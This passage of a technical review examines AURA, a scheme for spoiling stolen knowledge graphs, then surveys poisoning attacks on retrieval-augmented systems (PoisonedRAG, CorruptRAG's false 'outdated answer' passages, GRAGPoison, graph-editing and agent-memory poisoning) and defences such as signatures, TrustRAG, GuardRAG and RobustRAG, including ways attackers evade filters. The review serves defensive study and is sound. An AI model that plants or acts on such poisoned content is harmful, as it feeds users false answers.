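
The search returned at least one adulterant for every question. With GPT-4o on MetaQA, AURA made 94.7% of previously correct answers wrong, so 5.3% survived. Across the whole results table, the surviving share ranges from 4.4% to 5.7%. Wang and colleagues' headline claim presents the 5.3% as the thief's accuracy. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all questions answered correctly, would be lower because the clean system must have got some questions wrong too, though Wang and colleagues do not report how many. If it answered 80% correctly, a survival rate of 5.3% would leave the thief with correct answers to about 4.2% of all questions, plus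 any that the false facts happened to put right.

### What a spoiled answer contains

GPT-4o classified an answer as spoiled if its meaning differed from that of the answer from the clean graph, so a reply that added a false fact to the true one counted as spoiled. On MetaQA, 56.6% of the spoiled answers were of this kind, 24.7% were entirely wrong, and 18.7% were refusals.

A thief would therefore still see the true fact in about 59% of the answers that were correct before adulteration. Of those answers, 5.3% remained intact and 53.6% (56.6% of the other 94.7%) contained the truth beside something false.

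How much an answer that mixes true and false items helps the thief depends on the question. When asked for the genre of the film *Addicted*, the clean system answered "Drama, Thriller", and the adulterated one answered "Thriller, Drama, Comedy". If a drug company's rival got a list of three compounds, one of them false, its biologists could test all three. They would waste a third of their work, but the graph would still be far from worthless. Two different values for a safe dose would be much less useful, because the rival would have to find out which one was right.

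Questions that required several steps were slightly easier to spoil. The score on MetaQA rose from 94.7% for questions that follow one relation to 95.8% for those that follow three. This increase is surprisingly small. If each step independently had a 5.3% chance of being unaffected by the adulterants, only about one in 6,700 three-step answers would remain unspoiled, but one in 24 did. The model may already have known some of the answers, or GPT-4o may have marked a few wrong answers as correct regardless of the number of steps.

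These results give little support to Wang and colleagues' expectation that AURA will work even better on private data. Llama 2 7B has much less world knowledge than GPT-4o, yet its scores differ from GPT-4o's by at most half a point.

The instructions to the model probably matter more. In these tests, the prompt described the retrieved facts as the only source of truth. A thief who suspected adulteration could instead warn the model that many facts were false and tell it to point out contradictions, but Wang and colleagues did not test such a prompt. The models they tested date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may reason better about conflicting evidence.

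### Changing the thief's software or the owner's method

AURA worked about equally well whether the thief's system searched by name, by embedding or by both. All three methods easily found the right part of the graph because the test questions named their subjects clearly. The choice of framework also made little difference. The harmfulness score was 91.9% to 92.8% with Microsoft's GraphRAG and 93.2% to 96.6% with LlamaIndex, which is also widely used.

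The owner needed only one adulterant for each selected node to spoil more than 94% of answers, and using four added little. Choosing candidates at random, instead of by their measured effect on answers, lowered the score by 10% to 15%.

That last result matters because measuring every candidate could take a long time. Wang and colleagues do not report how long, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The system would generate about two million answers for the 19,924 selected nodes in WebQSP, with ten candidates per node and ten questions per candidate. At the three seconds per answer they measured, this would take about 69 days on a system that handled one question at a time. Many machines could share the work, but an owner with a limited budget might reasonably choose candidates at random and accept the lower score.

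### Nearly two false triples for every true one

Wang and colleagues added 252,145 false triples to MetaQA, which began with 134,741 true ones. The false share of the stolen copy is therefore:

252,145 / (252,145 + 134,741) = 65%

This seems hard to reconcile with their statement that "only a small number of adulterants are injected". The statement makes more sense if each false node counts as one adulterant, however many triples come with it. But they use the full 252,145 when they calculate how many adulterants a thief would detect.

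AURA adds so many triples because it copies whole neighbourhoods. Each false node brings a new triple for every link of the node it copies, and every edge in the graph touches at least one selected node. If each selected node got one false copy, AURA would copy every true triple once, or twice if the nodes at both ends were selected. That would add between 134,741 and 269,482 triples to MetaQA, and the actual number is within this range. False edges alone could not account for the actual number, since even four for each of MetaQA's 43,234 nodes would add only 172,936 triples.

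Choosing few nodes does not keep the graph small, because those nodes have many links. The owner's working copy of MetaQA grows to 2.87 times its original number of triples. Wang and colleagues do not give the number of false triples for the other three graphs, but if every selected node in WebQSP got a false copy, that graph would at least double.

### Added delay

The table compares the times in seconds for the clean graph and for an authorised system that removes the adulterants.

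| Graph | Retrieval, clean / AURA | Increase | Total, clean / AURA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | 0.31 / 0.33 | 6.45% | 3.33 / 3.37 | 1.20% |
| WebQSP | 1.22 / 1.78 | 45.90% | 4.20 / 4.79 | 14.05% |
| FB15k-237 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 10.34% | 3.34 / 3.39 | 1.50% |
| HotpotQA | 0.41 / 0.47 | 14.63% | 3.36 / 3.46 | 2.98% |

Most users would not notice an extra 0.59 seconds in an answer that already took 4.2 seconds. The increase is modest relative to total response time mainly because the language model takes about three seconds to write its answer. If the model took one second, the same extra retrieval time on WebQSP would make the whole answer about 25% slower.

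Decryption accounts for very little of the slowdown. Decrypting each flag takes 0.0095 milliseconds, so a typical question would have to return about 59,000 flags for decryption to explain the extra 0.56 seconds of retrieval on WebQSP. The extra time more likely comes from searching a bigger graph. That would be a concern for companies whose graphs are much larger than WebQSP, which was the largest graph tested and slowed down by far the most.

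### Attempts to find and remove the false facts

Wang and colleagues tried four ways of cleaning the stolen MetaQA graph:

- ODDBALL looks for nodes with unusual structure, such as an abnormal number of links. It detected 4.1% of the false triples.
- A method based on Node2Vec looks for triples whose parts do not seem to belong together. It detected 3.3%. With ODDBALL, it detected 5.5%.
- SEKA combines structure and meaning, and removed 5.5%.
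- TransE, the link prediction model described earlier, scores how plausible each triple is. Deleting those with low scores removed 19.8%.

The TransE attack lowered the harmfulness score from 94.7% to 82.3%, so 17.7% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. Even if the attack had deleted no true triples, 60% of the remaining graph would have been false. The reported results don't include how many true triples each method flagged, so it is hard to judge whether a thief could gain by using stricter settings.

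Wang and colleagues consider the TransE attack an especially hard test because they trained the model on the original, clean graph, which no thief would have. But the test also favours AURA. Its false edges are the ones that a link prediction model ranked as most plausible, so a second model of the same kind will probably rate them as plausible too. Wang and colleagues also do not explain how they scored false nodes, which have no embeddings in a model trained on the clean graph.

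They also tested false nodes and false edges separately. The structural method detected 20.7% of the adulterants when all were false nodes, and the semantic method detected 28.7% when all were false edges. Each method should detect less of a mixture than this, but the reported rates of 4.1% (structural) and 3.3% (semantic) are too low for mixing alone to explain. If each kind remained as easy to detect as before, false nodes could make up at most about 20% of the mixture and false edges at most about 12%, which leaves most of it unaccounted for. Perhaps each kind helps to hide the other, but the tests do not show how.

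### Clues that the tests did not cover

As Wang and colleagues describe them, none of the four methods looks for false nodes by comparing them with the nodes they copy. A thief who knows how AURA works could do this, because AURA copies only true links. Suppose AURA makes false copies of both *Titanic* and James Cameron. The real film now has links to Cameron and to his false copy, but the false film has a link only to the real Cameron. The thief could search for pairs in which one node has all the other's links and more, then delete the node with fewer.

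This rule would also delete some real nodes. For example, if an actor has only one film, the film's other actors share all of that actor's links. The rule should make fewer mistakes with well-connected nodes, which AURA tends to select. An owner could weaken the clue by leaving out some of the copied links and adding others, though the false node might then appear in fewer answers.

Contradictory facts could also reveal adulteration. Before adulteration, a search for *Addicted* returned five facts, including one release year, 2014. Afterwards, the results that Wang and colleagues list include the years 1997, 1999 and 2014, and name Meryl Streep as both a director and an actor in the film. A film normally has one release year, so a thief could notice the conflict. The thief would not know which year was right, but could drop all three or check only the conflicting facts. No test included a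 rule for handling such contradictions.

Wang and colleagues also did not try checking facts against public sources, which a language model could do without a team of experts. Qi and colleagues' estimate for rewriting the Enron emails works out to about 27 cents per million tokens. At that price, checking every triple in the adulterated MetaQA graph, at 100 tokens each, would cost about $10. The model would be much less help with a company's unpublished results. But a drug company's graph is likely to mix those with published facts about genes and diseases, and a thief could remove the false facts from the published part first.

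Many graphs also store a written description of each entity, and AURA leaves these unchanged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest altering the descriptions in future work. Without that change, a thief who read a description of *Titanic* that names Cameron as its director would see that the Scorsese edge is false. An owner could remove such descriptions, but the authorised system would then have to work without them. If the owner encrypted them instead, the system would have to decrypt them for each question.

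### What the encryption proof covers

Wang and colleagues' proof concerns a standard game in which an attacker chooses two messages, here 0 for a real item and 1 for an adulterant, and receives one of them encrypted. If the attacker can do no better than guess which message it is, the encrypted flags reveal nothing about which items are real. This assumes the randomised encryption discussed earlier.

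As printed, the second step of the proof gives the attacker a key labeled as the owner's. An attacker with the owner's key could decrypt every flag. The step is probably a mistake, because the key in it is newly generated and isn't used in the rest of the game. Deleting the step leaves the usual argument, which is sound.

The proof covers only the flags, so it doesn't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the defence is robust "even against adversaries with full knowledge of the defense mechanism". An attacker who searches for copied nodes or duplicate release years doesn't need to decrypt anything.

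### Why the system has to fetch everything

In Wang and colleagues' tests, authorised users got exactly the same retrieved facts as before adulteration, and answers with the same meaning, because the system fetched every relevant item. But a search limited to the top ten items would return only three or four true ones if adulterants appeared in proportion to their share of the MetaQA graph.

A cut-off on retrieved results also helps stop attackers from extracting the graph through queries. *GraphSteal* (2026) describes an attack that rebuilds a graph from a RAG system's answers but cannot reach facts that rank below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues found that attackers got more from each query when the system retrieved more entities and relations. An owner who removes the cut-off to make AURA's filter exact would lose this protection.

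The owner could keep both benefits by fetching everything, removing the adulterants and only then choosing the best ten facts for the model. The search would still have to cover the larger graph, which could be slow for a node with hundreds of thousands of links. Wang and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### Insiders who ask for clean answers

An authorised user can rebuild the graph from clean answers without stealing the stored copy. *KGDist* (Ma, Lv and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper co-written by Peizhuo Lv, one of AURA's two lead authors, describes such an attack. The attacker starts with entities from a small sample of text on the chosen subject, asks the system about them, keeps the relations that the system seems confident about, and uses newly found entities to write the next queries. Finally, the attacker removes redundant relations that form loops.

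Models that used the stolen graphs performed within 2.4% of those using the originals. The attack needed only 6% to 11% as many queries as an exhaustive search, and the stolen graphs took up less than 3.3% of the original storage space. This suggests that a thief with a particular task needs only a small part of a graph. However, Ma and colleagues tested older ways of combining language models with graphs, and their attack relied on the model's confidence scores, which a chat assistant may not reveal.

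Wang and colleagues cite this attack but rely on limiting access to internal users, monitoring, and rate limits to stop it. Limiting access to internal users does not fit their motivating example, in which the drug company's graph supports a commercial service.

Monitoring protects an entire graph better than its most valuable part. Song and colleagues allowed at most ten queries per entity in their main tests of GRASP. At that rate, covering all 43,234 entities in MetaQA would take more than 430,000 queries. An employee who sent ten a minute would need 30 days without a break, which any competent monitoring should notice. But 50 important entities would take only 500 queries, or two working weeks at 50 a day. Raising the limit above ten found more relations without reducing precision.

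An insider who had also copied the stored graph could check it against the assistant's answers. If the assistant names one director for *Titanic* and the stolen graph lists two, the extra one is probably false. A few thousand comparisons would give the thief enough labelled examples of true and false facts to train a program to look for adulterants in the rest of the graph. This would take far fewer queries than copying the graph through the assistant, but neither paper tests it.

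### Reactions from outside

No independent test of AURA or follow-up study appears to have come out by early December 2026, so every measurement of its performance comes from its developers. The French news report *Des chercheurs proposent un outil permettant d'empoisonner les données volées* includes comments on it from two security specialists. One of them, Bruce Schneier, chief of security architecture at the software company Inrupt and a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that adulterating data had never really worked well. He thought the idea clever but would use it only to support other protections. He was judging the general approach and did not discuss the test results, but an owner would be wise to follow his advice while the obvious clues remain untested.

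Joseph Steinberg, an American consultant on cybersecurity and AI, was more positive. He said the method could work for many kinds of system, and that companies had been planting false records in databases for years. A traditional marked database might contain one fake credit card number, whereas AURA contaminates the whole store. Steinberg therefore wanted to know how much performance a company would have to give up for the added security, and whether the method would work outside a laboratory.

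He also pointed out that AURA does nothing to stop a hidden intruder from changing the company's data. He thought this could be worse than theft, because the company's own AI would start giving wrong answers without anyone noticing. Even if the company discovered the break-in six months later, it might not know which facts to remove.

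## How outsiders corrupt a knowledge base

Steinberg worries about an intruder who has to break in before changing anything, but other attackers only have to get false content into a source that the system will later index.

Most research on poisoning concerns targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a question and a wrong answer in advance. Someone who asks about a company's finances might be falsely told that it is about to go bankrupt. Other questions get the same answers as before, so the owner may not notice the attack.

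### Retrieval and generation

The first full account of such an attack came from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. They set out two conditions that a planted passage must meet. For a target question *q*, a knowledge base *D*, a planted passage *p* and the attacker's answer *a*:

retrieval condition: *p* is among the top *k* passages for *q* in *D* ∪ {*p*}

generation condition: a model that reads only *p* answers *q* with *a*

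The second condition applies to the passage alone because a passage that fails to produce the intended answer by itself is unlikely to do so beside others that contradict it.

An attacker's passage often has to both resemble the question and state the false answer. On Natural Questions, the system always retrieved passages that only resembled the question, but they produced the attacker's answer in just 3% of cases. Passages that stated the false answer without imitating the question took about half the places in the search results and succeeded 69% of the time. Passages that did both succeeded 97% of the time. HotpotQA was an exception because the false statements were already close enough to the questions for the system to find them.

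PoisonedRAG builds each passage from text that resembles the question and a short false statement written by a language model. The attacker checks whether a model shown the statement gives the false answer, and has the statement rewritten if it doesn't. A working statement took fewer than three attempts on average. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can also tune the question-like text to that retriever, but this made little difference in most tests.

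Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions in each of three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each answer. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. It did about as well on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The automatic scoring slightly overstated success. It counted 97% of GPT-4's answers on Natural Questions as successes, while people who checked them counted 92%.

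A large knowledge base gives little protection because a planted passage competes only with the few passages closest to the question. But when five passages were planted and the retriever returned five, the model often received only planted passages. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five were planted. The table gives the success rate (%) for an attacker who knows nothing about the retriever.

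| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

A single planted passage determined the answer about half the time, although real passages outnumbered it four to one. One reason is that many real passages do not contain the answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five.

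### Attacks that need one passage

Planting five passages for every question takes effort and may attract attention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed an attack called CorruptRAG that plants only one per question. The passage presents the correct answer as out of date and the false answer as current. The attacker can get the correct answer by asking the system. A second version rewrites the passage in more natural prose so that it can also affect related questions.

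CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across four GPT models and the same three collections. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83% when it was limited to one passage and used no knowledge of the retriever. CorruptRAG's success rate was about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages instead of five.

The attack exploits behaviour that owners want. If a hospital's knowledge base contains both an old guideline and its replacement, the model should follow the replacement. But the model cannot distinguish a false correction from a real one by the wording alone.

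Newer attacks make the false correction more elaborate. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds invented events that explain why the answer changed and invented endorsements of the new answer from institutions. A single passage succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions and equalled or beat the best older attack in every test, by up to 11 percentage points. However, the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the stores in the main tests held between 115 and 9,139 real passages, so the results are weak evidence about large stores or leading commercial models.

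### More correct passages, not just more passages

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks on five collections, using GPT-4o-mini. They then expanded each collection to a medium and a large size by adding passages that answered the questions correctly. The table shows success rates (%) for PoisonedRAG when the attacker has no knowledge of the retriever, and for the natural-prose version of CorruptRAG.

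| Collection | PoisonedRAG: original / medium / large | CorruptRAG: original / medium / large |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62 / 11 / 3 | 88 / 50 / 20 |
| HotpotQA | 81 / 20 / 5 | 99 / 47 / 12 |
| MS-MARCO | 81 / 30 / 8 | 96 / 66 / 44 |
| BoolQ | 65 / 35 / 11 | 91 / 48 / 18 |
| SQuAD | 91 / 21 / 4 | 96 / 65 / 33 |

The extra passages pushed planted ones out of the top five and gave the model more evidence against those that remained. This explains how PoisonedRAG could work on 21 million Wikipedia passages but fail on a smaller collection with many correct passages. A fact is much harder to overwrite when it appears in dozens of documents than when it appears in a single internal report. Private knowledge bases are often valuable because they contain facts recorded in only one place.

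The benchmark seems to have used five planted passages per question, even for CorruptRAG, an attack designed to need only one. Its retrieval scores for CorruptRAG are as high as 1.00, which is possible only if the attacker plants as many passages as the system retrieves. The table therefore does not show how effective a single planted passage remains in an expanded collection.

One of the attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer blocked every target question on the original HotpotQA collection but none on either expanded version. Attacks also worked less well in multi-turn conversations, because the system rewrote the user's question before searching, so the planted passage matched it less closely.

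Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested ten language models on the original Natural Questions collection, from families that included GPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude. All were vulnerable, but Claude resisted much better than the others, especially when the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. Better reasoning will help less when the planted passage is the only one on its subject, because the model then has nothing to compare it with.

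Small differences in scores between papers mean little. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, PoisonedRAG scored 69% with one poisoned passage in the CorruptRAG tests but 62% with apparently five in the benchmark. More passages should not weaken the attack, so the gap probably comes from differences in the choice of questions and the scoring.

### Why graphs resist older attacks

Turning documents into a graph removes some planted text by accident. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, ran the PoisonedRAG attack against ordinary RAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG. They used four sets of about 300 questions, most of which required two linked facts. They also tested their own attack, GRAGPoison. The table gives the percentage of questions that each attack made the system answer wrongly.

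| Subject | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on Microsoft's GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4 | 57.6 | 89.2 |
| Geography | 71.6 | 59.3 | 76.1 |
| Medicine | 69.5 | 58.9 | 75.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4 | 68.4 | 96.4 |

The language model that builds the graph may leave out the planted claim, and it tends to keep the true claim if it reads both together. A false relation that gets through often leads to a new node with few links, while the search ranks well-connected nodes higher. *KEPo* (2026) reports that older attacks produce isolated pieces of graph that rank low in searches. Its own attack avoids this by planting a forged history of how a fact changed. Despite these obstacles, PoisonedRAG spoiled more than half the answers in every set, so graph building is at best a partial filter.

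### One false relation, many questions

In a graph, many questions can depend on the same relation. Suppose one user asks what side effects to expect from Drug X and another asks which patients should avoid it. If both answers depend on which protein the drug acts on, one false triple can spoil both. GRAGPoison looks for such relations in three steps:

1. A language model breaks each target question into the facts needed to answer it. The attacker picks the relation that the most questions share, then the one shared by the most remaining questions, and so on until every question depends on a chosen relation.
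2. For each chosen relation, the attacker plants text stating that the fact has changed, with a date and a reason.
3. The attacker plants more text that links the false entity to several others, so that the search treats it as well connected.

The attacker does not need to see the graph, because the language model infers the relations from the questions. The third step, adding supporting relations, is essential. Adding three of them raised the success rate by 40% to 60%.

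When GPT-4o wrote the planted text, each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. GRAGPoison needed 16% to 32% less text per question than PoisonedRAG. *GraphRAG under Fire* claims a 68% reduction in its introduction, but the best of these results used 68% as much text, a reduction of 32%. The advantage also depends on the attacker wanting to corrupt the answers to questions that share a relation.

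The main test of GRAGPoison counted any wrong answer as a success. When only the attacker's chosen answer counted, the attack still succeeded on 73.8% to 95.0% of questions. The answers to a random sample of other questions did not change, so an owner who spot-checked the system would probably see nothing wrong.

A larger graph gave little protection against the attack. As Liang and colleagues increased the source documents from a quarter of the general-knowledge collection to all of it, the attack's success rate fell only from 92.5% to 89.2%. Unlike the benchmark, this test did not deliberately add support for the facts under attack.

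### Changing a few words

An attacker may only need to edit existing text. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited documents before Microsoft's GraphRAG processed them.

The first attack targets particular questions. The attacker finds a small, closely linked part of the graph in which the subject of the question is central, traces it back to the source text, and has a language model rewrite a few passages. In tests on *The Little Prince*, the system gave the attacker's answer to 93.1% of questions, and results were similar for two Wikipedia articles. The attacker supposedly has no access to the owner's graph, but the method requires analysing one, so the attacker would have to build a copy from the same text. An outsider could do that with a Wikipedia article but not with a company's private reports.

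Wen and colleagues say the edits changed 48 of the 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, or less than 0.06%. However, 48 was the fewest words changed for any question, and the average was 155. The total also looks wrong, since the book has only about 17,000 words in English. If 94,496 is a count of characters, the average edit changed nearly 1% of the words.

The second attack damages the whole graph. Software that builds a graph has to recognise that a name in one sentence and "he" or "the president" in another refer to the same person. The attacker makes such references slightly vaguer, so the software creates several nodes where there should be one. Changing 60 words in an article on the Russo-Ukrainian war reduced the system's accuracy from 95% to 50%. Replacing words with synonyms without targeting these references reduced it only to 85%.

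Only 28% of the original edges remained after the 60 changes, although the new graph had slightly more edges than the old one. The attack may not have caused all of that difference, because a language model can extract different relations each time it reads a text, and there was no comparison of two graphs built from the unedited article. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of the attack's effect, but it was measured with only 20 to 30 questions per document.

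### Who can write to the store

Researchers mostly assume that the attacker can add text to the knowledge base. Lu and colleagues leave open whether any particular system would allow this, which depends on where the owner gets the documents.

Outsiders can most easily corrupt a knowledge base through public sources that anyone can edit. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2024), cited by Zou and colleagues, conservatively estimates that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If the owner collects pages from the wider web, an attacker can also publish fake news or set up a website, but the owner's software still has to find and accept the content.

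A company's internal store is harder for strangers to reach but may be open to many insiders. If the system indexes a shared drive, any employee or contractor who can save a file there can plant a passage. A supplier can also plant one in a report that somebody saves to the drive without checking.

Some AI agents save past tasks and solutions and retrieve them to guide later work, which gives outsiders another place to plant malicious text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that planted entries in such a memory could change what an agent did, including which tools it used, and that attacks written for ordinary RAG needed little adaptation. An outsider might not need direct access to the memory. If an agent reads a malicious web page and saves a summary, the page's false claims could stay in memory after the page is gone. Agents that search a document store are somewhat harder to mislead. PoisonedRAG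 succeeded on 52% to 72% of questions with one such agent, perhaps because the agent wrote its own search queries, which matched the planted text less closely.

Intruders have the most freedom. CodeWall said a single command could have rewritten the instructions for McKinsey's Lilli. Someone with the same access to a graph could change its triples directly, without getting false text past the software that builds the graph. In Fei, Fei and colleagues' *DMI-RAG*, the attacker adds, deletes and relabels edges in equal numbers. Corrupting 10% of the edges reduced the performance of standard GraphRAG systems by more than 20%. On a graph the size of WebQSP, 10% would be about 579,000 edges, far more than an attacker with a few target questions would need to change. An intruder can also delete the true facts that contradict a planted one, which nobody can do just by submitting a document.

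## Defending a knowledge base against planted content

An owner can try to stop a planted passage when it arrives, when the search retrieves it, or when the model writes an answer. If a user reports a wrong answer, the owner can also trace the answer to the passage that caused it. As *DenialRAG* (2026) points out, defences that work on retrieved passages start only after an attacker has poisoned the store.

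### Controls at the point of entry

The simplest control is to limit who can add or change documents. A company might let every employee read the knowledge base but only a few dozen publish to it, and hold all other submissions for review. Review takes staff time, so it suits a collection of medical guidelines better than one that indexes every email. A reviewer can also miss one false figure in a long report.

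A provenance record states where a passage came from, who submitted it, when, and what it replaced. The record has to stay with every chunk or triple that the software makes from the document. A digital signature makes it hard to forge:

signature = Sign(private key, H(text ‖ source ‖ date))

H is again a hash function, applied here to the text, source and date joined together. Anyone with the matching public key can check that these are the ones the publisher signed. An intruder who alters a passage cannot produce a valid signature for the new text without the private key. Signing each triple would also fix a weakness in AURA, where an intruder can copy an encrypted flag from a real triple to a planted one. Separate signatures do not reveal that an intruder has deleted a passage or restored an old version, so the owner also needs a signed list of the database's current contents.

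A signature shows who vouched for a text, but not that the text is true. If a company's software signs everything on a shared drive, a supplier's poisoned report gets a valid signature as soon as an employee saves it there.

Software can also screen documents. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines an entry check with two later ones. The entry check scores each document's wording. The retrieval check ranks documents by trust, which depends partly on their source and partly on how well they agree with the other retrieved documents. Finally, three language models from different companies answer the question and vote.

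On the 2.68 million passages of Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 79% of questions without a defence and on 1% with all three checks. The entry check accounted for nearly all of this reduction, because PoisonedRAG copies the target question word for word into each planted passage. When Mohanty and colleagues left the question out and gave each planted document an ordinary title, all 500 documents they tested passed the entry check. This modified attack succeeded on 62% of questions with the full defence and 56% with none.

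The two later checks failed together because they rely on the same passages. Planted passages agree with one another, so the trust ranking began to favour them once they made up 21% of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. The three models received the same poisoned text, and their agreement reached 96% while the attack succeeded almost every time. The vote takes three to six model calls per question instead of one, and the extra calls gave no protection against this attacker.

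### Filters that look for groups of planted passages

Early filters measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexity scores of planted and genuine passages overlapped considerably.

Their own filter uses the fact that several passages written to support one false answer tend to resemble one another. It has four steps:

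1. It sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings.
2. It measures how much wording the passages in a group share, and removes a group only if they share a lot. This protects genuine passages that happen to be grouped with a single planted one.
3. The language model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining passages, and discards those that conflict or are irrelevant.
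4. The model decides whether to answer from its own knowledge or from the passages.

The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded (%) on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the answers.

| Planted passages per question | No defence | Grouping only (steps 1 and 2) | All of TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 50 | 9 |
| 2 | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 98 | 19 | 1 |
| 5 | 98 | 6 | 2 |

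Grouping does little against a single planted passage because there are no similar planted passages to group it with. In that case, most of the protection comes from what the model learned in training. Without any documents, the model answered 70% of these questions correctly. The same knowledge helped TrustRAG raise accuracy on clean data from 71% to 82%.

This is a problem for the owner of a private store, because a model that has never seen the company's facts has nothing to compare a planted passage with. The results for grouping alone are therefore a better guide to what the owner can expect. The model might also discard a true internal finding because it contradicts older public sources. TrustRAG makes three model calls per question and took 2.1 to 2.3 times as long as an undefended system.

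In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested TrustRAG independently. They planted one passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and had Llama 3 8B answer them. TrustRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 35% to 11%, as measured by a language model that judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's false claim. The number of answers that contained the claim stayed at 60, because TrustRAG removed it from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read those answers, they found that 14 of the 20 new ones mentioned the claim only to question or reject it. The defence had caused real failures in the other six.

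Simply telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised its endorsement of the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

A newer filter avoids extra model calls altogether. The system that Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, describe retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest. It then scores each group:

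suspicion = relevance · log(size + 1) / spread

Relevance is the similarity between the question and the group's average embedding, and spread is the passages' average distance from that average. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score if it has at least three passages. With five planted passages and Llama 2 13B, attack success fell from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA and from 80% to 2% on Natural Questions.

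Jiao and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the filter's decisions. The attacker wrote 15 passages for each question and planted the five least likely to form a tight group. The attack's success rate fell only from 77% to 23%, and the system answered 64% of the questions correctly. The filter is even less likely to stop an attacker who plants a single passage, as in CorruptRAG, because its rule needs a group of three.

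The same rule can remove good evidence. GuardRAG's accuracy was 90% on clean data but fell to 72% when the store held several genuine passages that made the same point in different words. Company stores contain many such passages, for example when five departments summarise the same policy.

Another filter measures how much attention the model gives each passage as it writes. In *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), attackers who knew about this filter succeeded 22% of the time on average and 35% at most, but their attacks required long computation.

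### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each retrieved passage alone and the system then combines the answers. One planted passage can therefore corrupt only one of these answers. RobustRAG does not try to identify the planted passage.

For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Suppose a user asks which protein Drug X acts on and the system fetches five passages. The right answer is certain to win if, among the genuine passages:

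votes for the right answer − votes for the most popular wrong answer > number of planted passages

A passage that does not contain the answer does not count as a vote. The table assumes that every planted passage supports the wrong answer that already has the most votes.

| Planted | Genuine: right answer | Genuine: same wrong answer | Genuine: no answer | Final vote, right to wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
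| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4–1 | Safe |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2–1 | Safe |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2–2 | Tie |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1–1 | Tie |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3–2 | Safe |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2–3 | Wrong answer wins |

A single planted passage is outnumbered four to one, but it can force a tie if most of the genuine passages contain no answer or one of them is wrong. Many real questions are close to this limit because often only one or two of the retrieved passages are relevant.

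Reading passages separately also weakens CorruptRAG's main technique, because a passage that labels the right answer as outdated cannot influence how the model reads the others. But a genuine update gets no extra weight either. If three old documents give last year's safe dose and one new document corrects it, the vote selects the old dose.

Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore counts each keyword once per answer and keeps those that appear often enough. In the tests with short answers, the threshold was:

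min(0.2 · *n*, 3)

Here *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. The model then writes the final answer using only the keywords that meet the threshold. If all ten retrieved passages produce an answer, the threshold is 2, and a word found only in the planted passage is dropped. If only five do, the threshold is 1, so the planted word is kept and the model may use it in the final answer. A second version, for models whose word probabilities are available, adds up the probabilities from the separate readings at each step. One passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

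### What the guarantee covers

When one of ten passages is planted, RobustRAG guarantees correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model. For short-answer questions, it guarantees correct answers to 31–38% of RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, and 26–36% of Natural Questions. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. RobustRAG may still answer the remaining questions correctly, but it doesn't guarantee that.

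The limit applies to planted passages among those retrieved, not in the whole store. If five of the ten retrieved passages are planted, the guarantee covers no questions. Calculating the guarantee requires known correct answers and clean passages, so an owner can measure how much of a test set is safe but cannot certify a particular answer.

In actual attacks with one planted passage among ten, the keyword version reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate on RealtimeQA from 80% to 15% with Mistral 7B. Accuracy on clean data was 71%, versus 69% without the defense. Across all the question-answering tests, clean accuracy fell by at most seven points.

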